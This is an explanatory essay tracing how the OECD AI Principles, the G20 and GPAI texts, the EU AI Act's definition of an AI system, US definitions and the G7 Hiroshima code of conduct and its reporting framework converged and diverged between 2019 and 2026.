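# How international AI principles and definitions converged, 2019 to 2024

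## 2019 to 2021: the OECD Principles and their first borrowers

International AI principles are statements in which governments agree on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Most are short and not legally binding. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the European Union produced a set of principles, a code of conduct, a treaty and a law on AI. Their drafters borrowed freely from one another, and the texts share a nearly identical definition of an AI system. Policy writers usually call this convergence, which can mean that governments adopt the same wording or that they impose similar rules on the companies and agencies that use AI. Anyone can check the wording by comparing the texts, but it is much harder to show that the rules are similar, and shared wording doesn't guarantee that they are.

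### The four bodies and what they can issue

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including the United States, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Türkiye and most of the EU. Its governing council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which have no legal force. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is therefore not legally binding. Governments that accept it, including non-members, become Adherents. They make a political commitment, and other governments expect them to do their best to follow it.

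The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty and cannot legislate. Its leaders and ministers issue political statements.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to both. According to the Council of Europe, it dates from 1949, sits in Strasbourg, has 46 member countries and is home to the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments negotiate treaties there, and a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Two EU bodies have confusingly similar names: the European Council, where heads of government meet, and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws. *Glossary:European Council* (2021), published by the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, distinguishes all three and lists the Council of Europe as a "non-EU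 organisation".

Of the four, only the EU can pass laws, called regulations, that take effect in its member countries without a vote by their national parliaments.

### The 2019 Recommendation

The OECD held its first forum on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to convene an expert group to work out what principles might look like. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and the technical community, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their output into a draft, approved it at a special meeting in mid-March, and sent it to the ministers, who adopted it on 22 May 2019. The process took about a year, which is quick for an intergovernmental text, and it probably helped that the principles were not enforceable.

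Forty-two countries initially accepted the Recommendation. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members.

The text contains five principles and five recommendations for governments. The principles apply mainly to "AI actors", the OECD's term for everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who only deploy one. The table gives the principles and recommendations as they stood in 2019, before the OECD reworded several in May 2024.

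| Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Everyone involved should steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, such as greater creativity, less inequality and a healthier environment |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as room for a human to decide |
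| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough plain information to contest the outcome |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse; AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should answer for how their systems work and for respecting the other four principles |
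| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments should consider long-term funding for research and for open, representative datasets that respect privacy |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments should develop infrastructure and ways of sharing AI knowledge, and consider arrangements for the safe sharing of data |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments should help trustworthy AI move from the laboratory into use, and review their existing rules |
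| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments should equip people with skills, support displaced workers and promote responsible use of AI at work |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments should work together on the principles, on technical standards and on comparable statistics |

Recommendation 2.3 comes closest to regulation, but it leaves governments wide discretion. They "should consider using experimentation", meaning controlled settings (regulators call them sandboxes) where firms can test AI systems and scale them up "as appropriate". A government that considers a sandbox and decides against it has fully complied. The second paragraph has governments review and adapt their regulatory frameworks, again "as appropriate", to encourage innovation and competition. Nobody is assigned to judge what is appropriate, and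 there is no deadline, no list of systems that need rules, and no indication of whether a country should pass an AI statute. The only reference to protecting the public is the word "trustworthy" in "trustworthy AI".

Very different legal regimes can therefore implement the same sentence. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited both the EU's AI Act and the United Kingdom's approach under 2.3. The AI Act bans some AI systems and requires assessments for others, while in the United Kingdom existing regulators apply non-binding principles in their own sectors. Both counted as implementation, although a company selling the same product in both places would face different rules.

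### The G20 copy

The G20 was the first to borrow the OECD Principles, less than three weeks after their adoption. It is a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the G7 countries. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. In a joint statement, they committed to a human-centred approach guided by "G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation", and specified that these were non-binding (G20, 2019). G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

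The annex containing the principles, also issued by the G20 (2019), reproduces the OECD's ten provisions almost word for word. The ministers left out the OECD's definitions, so the G20 text does not define an AI system. They also left out the instruction to report on implementation within five years. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

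So China and Russia endorsed the half of the principles that applies to whoever builds or runs AI, but not the half about government policy. A government that operates AI systems is also an AI actor, though, so Principle 1.2 applies to it, including the respect for human rights and "democratic values". Governments that disagreed sharply about what those words require could all support them, since none had agreed to have its compliance checked. Neither China nor Russia was among the OECD's Adherents at the end of 2023.

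The G20's digital ministers returned to their copy of the principles in July 2020. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* records that they reaffirmed their support and attached examples of national policies. They grouped the examples under the headings of the recommendations, which they had only noted a year before.

### The Global Partnership on AI

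A second early borrower began as an international study group on AI, which Canada and France called for in June 2018, almost a year before the OECD text existed. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed a group that would bring government experts together with scientists, industry and civil society and be "able to work independently". That December, the two governments announced a mandate for the group, now named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, on subjects from scientific advances to geopolitics.

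By the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, the panel had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The United States was the only G7 country that refused to join, partly because it was concerned that the new group would conflict with the OECD's framework, Bloomberg (2020) reported. The United States reversed its position in May 2020. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), senior officials had apparently concluded that staying out would give China too much influence.

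Fifteen founding members launched GPAI on 15 June 2020: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and the EU. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied GPAI's work to the values "elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris. Centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris, and later Tokyo, supported the practical projects. Experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Uses of AI against COVID-19 were an early extra task. GPAI was meant to produce applied research and pilot projects, to set its work apart from the policy analysis the OECD already did.

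GPAI made commitment to the OECD's principles a condition of entry instead of writing rival ones. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), an applicant could commit either to the values of the OECD Recommendation or to principles in an annex, which were copied verbatim from the Recommendation. A country could therefore accept the principles without adhering to the Recommendation itself. India, a founding member of GPAI, Senegal and Serbia had presumably joined this way, since none of them was on the list of Adherents in December 2023.

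GPAI lasted four years as a separate body. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting its secretariat was due to expire at the end of 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. According to a GPAI concept note (2024), members extended the arrangement by six months while a working group, initially of 18 countries, considered whether to move the secretariat out of the OECD or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name. They chose the merger, one benefit of which was lower costs. Members outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year, whereas the old secretariat had cost a member €54,000.

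The OECD (2024) announced the merged partnership in New Delhi in July 2024, with 44 countries. All members, including those outside the OECD, have equal standing and take decisions by consensus. But the secretariat belongs to the OECD, and the OECD's rules of procedure and budget process apply. GPAI's expert groups joined the OECD's own network of experts. A report can carry the GPAI name only after the member governments' plenary has approved it, and experts who want to publish outside the agreed programme must use a separate, affiliated brand. The partnership is therefore less independent than the study group of 2018. The merger also settled the earlier American worry about a conflict with the OECD.

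As of 2026 GPAI has 46 member countries plus the EU, and more than 500 experts, according to its own *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia are the newest members. New applicants must now adhere to the Recommendation itself. GPAI's ministerial council met in New Delhi in February 2026, and the summary by its co-chairs, from Singapore and Korea, describes plans for a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, more data on computing capacity and investment, and further analysis of AI agents (GPAI, 2026). The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) is typical of the recent output. It uses interviews with practitioners to examine how organisations build, use and govern AI agents, and it appeared in the OECD's own series of AI papers with GPAI among its keywords. The partnership now mostly produces evidence and tools, and it affects convergence chiefly through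 its membership rule.

### What the OECD's 2024 review measured

In 2019, ministers ordered a report due within five years, and the OECD delivered it in April 2024. The report drew mainly on a database of national AI policies and a questionnaire that the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023. Twice a year, the OECD invites contact points in each government to report their country's AI policies for the database.

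By then the Recommendation had 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. (GPAI's 46 countries are a different set, without Egypt, Peru, Romania or Ukraine.) Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from Adherents and the EU. The OECD concluded that the evidence indicated progress in implementing each of the ten provisions.

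The database records only that a government reported a policy and that the policy fits under one of the ten headings. It doesn't show that the government acted on the Recommendation, as "implementing" suggests. The headings are broad enough to cover most AI policies. Any research grant programme fits 2.1, and any supercomputer fits 2.2. Adherents reported about 290 initiatives under 2.1, 400 under 2.2 and over 200 under 2.4. These three figures already add up to more than 850, so some initiatives must be counted more than once.

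Some of the review's examples of implementation predate the Recommendation, so they cannot be effects of it. Under transparency, the review cites a French law that opened up the algorithms used by government and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both from 2016. The influence may have run the other way, since government experts helped draft the principles and would have drawn on their countries' existing policies.

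Later policies are also hard to attribute to the Recommendation. Interest in AI rose everywhere after 2019, and the 170 initiatives from jurisdictions that had not adhered suggest that governments would have written strategies anyway. Showing that the Recommendation made a difference would require evidence that Adherents changed course after signing in ways that comparable non-Adherents did not. Self-reported lists can't provide that evidence. The officials who fill them in have good reason to list everything they can, and the OECD, which counts the entries, also wrote the standard.

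The questionnaire is closer to direct evidence, since it asked governments about the Principles themselves. Most Adherents reported that adhering had helped them, and a few were neutral. Their main complaint was that such high-level principles were difficult to turn into practical measures, and several thought that addressing the risks would also require regulation. Some of the results rest on few replies, however. The OECD reported that most Adherents saw cyber threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart behind that finding aggregates only seven replies, compared with seventeen for the matching chart on opportunities.

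Better evidence of influence comes from cases where a government names its source or copies distinctive language. The review reports that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles in their national strategies, and that Israel and the United Kingdom did so in the principles they gave their regulators. These cases show influence, though they don't establish that the resulting policies are alike. The clearest example is the OECD's one-sentence definition of an AI system, which both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty use.

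## 2021 to 2025: one definition rewritten, shared and read differently

The 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could pursue "a given set of human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It added that AI systems operate with different degrees of autonomy. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that the drafters defined an "AI system" rather than "AI" itself because a system is more concrete for a policy to apply to. In 2023 the OECD rewrote most of the definition, and the EU copied the new version into the AI Act, but the OECD and the European Commission disagree about whether the new version covers a chess program.

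### The revision of November 2023

OECD countries approved the new wording on 8 November 2023, six months before they revised the rest of the Recommendation. They moved early partly to stay in line with work on AI in the EU and Japan, according to the OECD's *AI system definition update*.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers write some objectives into a system, but others arise from its rules or training data |
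| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The definition should reflect the role of input, and how people build a system as well as what it does |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | the same list plus "content" | Generative AI produces text, images and video |
| "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "Physical" is clearer, and other international texts were using it |
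| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, and readers could take the old phrase to mean that one system's autonomy varies over time |

The new phrase about objectives is probably the most important change. Under the 2019 text, a lawyer could argue that a system fell outside the definition because nobody had specified its goal. This was a problem because an AI system's objectives may not be explicit. In one OECD example, a self-driving car may have a rule to stop at red lights, but the rule's purpose, avoiding accidents, appears nowhere in the code. In another, engineers train a large language model to imitate human writing and may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. The OECD still maintains that humans are involved at the start of every AI system's development.

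In machine learning, inference usually means running a finished model to get an output. The Explanatory Memorandum, the guide to the new definition that the OECD (2024) published in March 2024, also applies "infers" to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data. A system can therefore meet the definition because of how its developers built it, even if it only applies a fixed formula in use.

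Adaptiveness matters to regulators because the results of a safety test done before a system's release may no longer hold if the system keeps learning afterward. A regulator would then need assurances about every future version, which are much harder to get.

### Which phrases came first

An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council of the EU and the elected European Parliament each settle on amendments, and then the two negotiate a common text. The AI Act went through several published or leaked drafts, so readers can check when each phrase appeared.

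| Text | Objectives | "Infers" | "Content" | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | human-defined | no | no | real or virtual |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | human-defined | no | yes | those the system interacts with |
| Council presidency draft, November 2021 | human-defined | yes | yes | those the system interacts with |
| Council position, December 2022 | "a given set" | yes | yes | those the system interacts with |
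| Parliament draft, March 2023 | explicit or implicit | no | no | physical or virtual |
| OECD, November 2023 | explicit or implicit | yes | yes | physical or virtual |
| AI Act, 2024 | explicit or implicit | yes | yes | physical or virtual |

The Commission's proposal stayed close to the OECD's 2019 text but added "content" to the list of outputs, two and a half years before the OECD did. It also limited AI systems to software built with techniques from a long annex, which included statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods. McCann FitzGerald's *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*, a law firm's briefing, suggests that the Commission wanted a definition broad enough to still apply as technology changed.

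Many governments thought the definition was too broad. Eighteen sent written comments in autumn 2021, and Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, drafted a narrower version. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), an AI system "infers how to achieve a given set of human defined objectives" through learning, reasoning or modelling. This is the earliest of these drafts to use the verb "infers". The Council's *Progress report* (2021) explains that the narrower wording was meant to exclude traditional software that is "normally not considered as artificial intelligence".

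The Council went further in the position it adopted in December 2022. It required a system to have "elements of autonomy", as Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) notes. It also narrowed the eligible techniques to machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", according to Pingen's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). This removed the separate category for statistical methods.

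The idea of inference was older than the Council's draft, though. A 2020 US statute that adapted the OECD's definition already described AI systems that "use model inference" to work out options. The Council used "infers" before the OECD added the word to its definition, but it may well have taken the idea from people who had worked on the OECD's version.

Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reported that Parliament's drafters aligned their definition with the OECD's at the request of several political groups and industry organisations. But their draft of 3 March 2023, reproduced in Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, includes "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", neither of which was in the OECD's definition at the time. The draft also lacks the Council's terms "content"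 and "infers", so Parliament wasn't just editing the Council's text either.

Parliament's drafters may have seen the OECD's work in progress, or the OECD may have taken the phrases from Parliament. The OECD had evidently been rethinking the objectives already, because *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), its slides for a February 2022 conference, gives a version of the definition without "human-defined". But the slides don't include "explicit or implicit", and the public record does not show who wrote that phrase.

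The last step, in which the EU copied the OECD's sentence, is clearer. EU drafts had used several of the new phrases first, but the OECD's sentence of November 2023 was the first to contain all of them. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that the EU was expected to adopt it, and on 9 December the Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act. Article 3(1) of the final Act matches the OECD's text for 29 words in a row, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to the end of the sentence. No earlier EU draft in the table matches it nearly as closely.

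The EU itself adhered to the Recommendation in spring 2024, bringing the number of Adherents to 47. Its negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, which copied the Recommendation's definition.

### What the EU added in the recitals

The final EU and OECD definitions differ in one way. The OECD observes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy. The EU moved autonomy into the main sentence, where an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) therefore treats some autonomy as necessary, but adaptiveness as optional because of the word "may". The autonomy condition excludes very few systems. A system that needs a person to type in every input can still meet it, as long as the person doesn't control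 or exactly specify the output.

Recital 12 makes a bigger difference. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles. According to recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The OECD's definition has no equivalent. In Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a near-final text of the Act, the passage is still recital 6 and is labelled as coming from the Council's secretariat. That fits with the Council's effort since 2021 to exclude traditional software. The Council accepted the OECD's broad sentence in the article but regained some of the narrower scope through the recital.

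The same recital calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", partly to "facilitate international convergence", but then adds an exclusion that the OECD doesn't share.

The recital also counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI. Developers encode facts and rules in these systems, often from human experts, instead of training them on data, and the systems draw conclusions from what was encoded. The Commission gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example. But people wrote all the rules in those programs, as they do in ordinary rule-based software. It is hard to distinguish expert systems from such software, and recital 12 doesn't offer a test.

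### The chess program

The Commission tried to specify which systems the definition covers in its guidelines of July 2025. One example it gives of a system outside the definition is a chess program that uses minimax, a standard method for two-player games.

A minimax program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to a set depth. A formula written by the programmers scores every position at that depth, for instance by counting the pieces left. The program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. It then works backwards from the scores to find the move with the best guaranteed score.

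Such a program seems to fit the OECD's definition easily. Its input is the position on the board, its explicit objective is the highest score, and its output is a decision that changes a virtual environment. The Explanatory Memorandum lists "game-playing systems" and "planning algorithms" as examples of AI systems with explicit objectives. The OECD also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from "its prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game".

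The Commission reached the opposite conclusion from nearly identical wording. It classed minimax as a "classical heuristic", a problem-solving technique that applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. It can cite recital 12 in support, since people wrote both the search procedure and the scoring formula.

This reasoning isn't very convincing. Nobody wrote a rule for which move to play in a given position, so the program has to work that out. Learning from data can't be the test, because the recital covers systems that don't learn from data. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and minimax is a standard search method. The Commission adds that heuristic methods may lack adaptability, but it had already explained that an AI system doesn't need to be adaptive. Its 2021 proposal listed search methods in the annex, so the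 chess program would have been an AI system under that definition.

### Logistic regression

The same guidelines also cast doubt on logistic regression, which, unlike chess programs, affects people's lives. This method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from past cases. A lender might use it to analyze the income, debts and repayment history of thousands of former customers. The method finds the weight for each factor that best fits who repaid and who didn't, and the lender applies those weights to new applicants.

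This is a simple form of machine learning. The weights come from data rather than a human rule, so it appears to meet the definition during the building phase. The Commission accepts that such models can infer but excludes them from the definition, in a passage on systems that improve mathematical optimisation, because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that a system's use over many years is one indication of this.

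The passage is confusing. On a narrow reading, it excludes only software that speeds up or approximates established calculations, such as a model that helps a weather simulation run faster. On a broad reading, it excludes logistic regression altogether. The broad reading would conflict with another of the Commission's examples, an email filter trained on messages that people have labelled as spam. The guidelines count this filter as AI, and logistic regression is a common way to build one.

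The answer matters because the AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. A lender that uses logistic regression, an older method, could cite the guidelines to argue that these duties don't apply to it, while a competitor with a neural network could not, even if both models turned down the same applicants.

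The lender would still be taking a legal risk, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give an exhaustive list of the systems it covers or excludes.

### Should the definition be narrow?

Scholars disagreed about the definition's scope long before the guidelines appeared. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, noted complaints that the Commission's original definition was too broad, and saw both good and bad in the Council's changes. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, argued for a broad definition. They wanted a dedicated AI Office to have wide freedom to adapt the Act to particular sectors and uses, so that how the Act applied wouldn't depend on the definition alone.

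In *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2025) also favours a broad definition that leaves room for future technology, but puts more weight on certainty. Boone argues that the definition should be clear and changed only through the EU's legislative process. The 2021 proposal would have failed that test because it let the Commission update the annex of techniques by itself. The final Act has no such annex, but companies will plan around the guidelines, which can change what counts as AI in practice without a vote in Parliament.

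The OECD answers complaints about breadth much as Renda and Engler do. It describes its definition as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and accepts that "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor" it for a specific context. It also points out that a simple system can still be risky.

This seems the better approach for the AI Act, which already sorts systems by risk once they meet the definition. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so counting the chess program as AI would have placed none on its developer. Excluding whole methods is more dangerous, because a system outside the definition escapes the Act's bans as well as its paperwork. The Act prohibits social scoring by AI systems, but a crude formula could be enough for a government to run such a scheme.

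The drawback is that every jurisdiction adds its own criteria. If each narrows the OECD's definition differently, a company can't assume that a product that counts as AI in one place will count in another.

The EU negotiated amendments to the AI Act in 2026, but there is no sign that it reopened the definition of "AI system". The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not change the definition in Article 3(1). In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was discussing a later deadline for national sandboxes and a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The negotiators agreed to word the ban narrowly so that it wouldn't cover harmless systems. They limited the scope of one rule rather than the definition, much as the OECD recommends.

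### Old and new wording in the United States

The United States joined other countries in approving the 2023 revision, but its main federal definition still follows the old wording. That definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. It includes the phrases "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments", and does not mention content. Revising the Recommendation did not change the Act, since only Congress can amend a statute.

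That definition has spread well beyond research policy. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, found that many executive orders under both Biden and Trump use it, as do many federal bills. Others rely on a separate definition from a 2018 defence act, which has five alternative parts, including one that covers any system "designed to think or act like a human". So federal law doesn't have a single definition of AI, and neither of its two main definitions matches the OECD's current text.

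How much this matters is debatable. A chatbot probably meets the 2020 definition anyway, because a language model generates text by making one prediction after another. The Commission's guidelines similarly describe content as technically a sequence of predictions or decisions. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is more open to dispute when systems learn their goals from data. The 2020 Act imposes few duties on companies, so they have had little reason to contest its wording, but that would change if Congress reused it in a law with penalties. Adams and colleagues add that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling weakened federal agencies' power to interpret unclear statutes, so Congress can no longer count on an agency to fix an outdated definition.

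The states have moved faster than the federal government. Colorado based the definition in its 2024 AI Act on the OECD's 2023 revision, including the word "content". Texas used the same wording in its 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that applies to developers of the most advanced models, defines an AI model with the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" but leaves out the list of outputs. A company in Texas or California can therefore be subject to a state law based on the 2023 definition while federal agencies work from the 2019 one.

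## 2023 to 2026: the G7 code, the AI summits and the debate over interoperability

A definition of an AI system settles only which products a rule applies to. In 2023 the G7 took up what the developers of those products should have to do. ChatGPT had just put generative AI on the agenda of heads of government, and the G7's members were taking different approaches to regulation. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's legal analysis, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), the EU was negotiating a binding law for all sectors, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. The G7 aimed for interoperability between these approaches rather than trying to merge them. National rules could differ, but the compliance work a company did under one should also count under another.

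### The Hiroshima process

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023 and adopted an action plan for interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI" (G7, 2023). According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they also agreed to discuss generative AI as soon as possible. Three weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and promised in their communiqué (excerpted by Japan's Cabinet Office) to advance talks on AI governance and interoperability. They gave their digital ministers until the end of the year to run what became the Hiroshima AI Process.

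At this stage the G7 worried mostly about harmful content. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found that the G7's statements emphasised threats to human rights and freedom more than AI's inherent risks, such as unpredictability. The G7's focus changed within months. On 7 September the ministers endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7, 2023). On 30 October the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI (G7, 2023). The code's list of dangers includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

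The principles and the code contain the same 11 actions, but the code adds detailed instructions. In December the ministers endorsed a wider package that included a version of the principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. This version has a twelfth principle, on responsible use, that is not in the code.

### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary, and the G7 presented it as building on the OECD Principles. The table groups the code's 11 actions by what a developer would have to do and compares them with the OECD's 2019 text.

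| What a developer should do | Actions | Nearest OECD provisions | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix dangers before and after release | 1, 2 | 1.4 | Independent outside testing, a list of specific hazards, and suggested rewards for people who report flaws |
| Protect the model from theft | 6 | 1.4 | Security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a programme to detect insider threats |
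| Tell others about systems, incidents and policies | 3, 4, 5 | 1.3, 1.5 | A public report on every significant new release, and sharing of safety information with other developers and governments |
| Help people recognise AI-generated content | 7 | 1.3 | Watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible |
| Manage training data and protect rights in it | 11 | 1.2, 1.4 | Safeguards for copyright and other intellectual property |
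| Direct research, products and standards towards public goals | 8, 9, 10 | 1.1, 2.1, 2.5 | Requests to companies that the OECD had mostly addressed to governments |

The G7 code borrows some of its wording almost verbatim from the OECD. It calls for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions made during system development", and the OECD uses almost the same phrase for the whole life of a system. Its instruction that systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks also comes from the OECD.

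The most substantial additions are in actions 1, 6 and 7. Principle 1.4 calls for secure and safe systems but gives engineers very little guidance. The code lists specific dangers for developers to look for, such as help with chemical weapons, hacking ability, or a failure that sets off a chain reaction across a city. It also calls for storing model weights where few people can reach them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, a problem that hardly arose with the systems governments had in mind in 2019.

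Other parts of the code are weaker. On copyright, the G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards". Action 9 asks companies to prioritize systems that address problems like climate change, but doesn't specify what they should give up to do so. The code also sets no threshold for an "advanced AI system". Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this was probably deliberate, to leave room for new technology, but it means a company has to decide for itself whether the code applies.

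### The OECD revises its Principles

On 3 May 2024, OECD ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation. Several of the changes resemble the G7 code that the Recommendation was meant to underpin. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should now explain a system's "capabilities and limitations". Six months earlier, the G7 had asked developers to report the same things. The Principles also now cover intellectual property, misuse and disinformation, which were all in the code.

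Every G7 country is also an OECD member, the OECD had written the background report for the Hiroshima process, and everyone involved was reacting to the same new products, so it would be too strong to say that the OECD copied the G7. Parts of the OECD's revision also have no equivalent in the G7 code. Principle 1.4 now says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD also moved the duties on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and added a reference to environmental sustainability.

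The heading of recommendation 2.3 changed from "Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI" to "Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI". The OECD attributes this to the growing number of AI policies around the world. Under the revised text, governments should use "outcome-based approaches", which specify a result and leave the method open, and cooperate across borders to promote interoperable policies. But the new sentence ends with "as appropriate", a qualification that also weakened the 2019 text. The OECD's next review of how governments apply the Recommendation is due by 2029, with later ones at least every ten years.

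### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave this job to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included AI developers, research institutes and firms that sell compliance and auditing services. The plan was then to compare the questionnaire with existing reporting schemes and cut duplicate questions.

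The OECD launched the finished version of the G7's AI reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Its article *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) lists 13 companies that had promised to take part. Seven were Japanese, including NTT and Fujitsu, and six were American, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. None came from Europe or Canada, where the other five G7 countries are.

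Counts for the first round of reporting vary. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, mentions 19 companies in April 2025, while the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which analyses the results, covers 20 organisations. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page counts 25 reports. The highest figure may include reports submitted after the analysis, since organisations could submit at any time.

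*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the results, describes large differences between organisations. Big technology firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, where the public can't see it. Contact with universities and governments was common, but contact with civil society was less developed.

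The reports are most useful for showing that few organisations had put watermarks or other technical markers into practice, although most told users in some way that AI was involved. Those testing such markers were mainly larger firms. Action 7 had asked for them a year and a half before the first reports came out. Several participants also said that filling in the questionnaire had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives, a real but modest benefit for an international monitoring scheme.

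A published report does not prove that an organisation follows the code. Organisations write their own answers, and the OECD's accounts of the scheme describe no outside check on the accuracy of those answers. A company may report that it tests models before release without revealing how long the testers had, what they found or whether the launch went ahead regardless. Even an accurate report would not show that the code changed the company's behaviour, because the company may already have been doing the same things. Participation is also voluntary, so developers that take few precautions can stay out.

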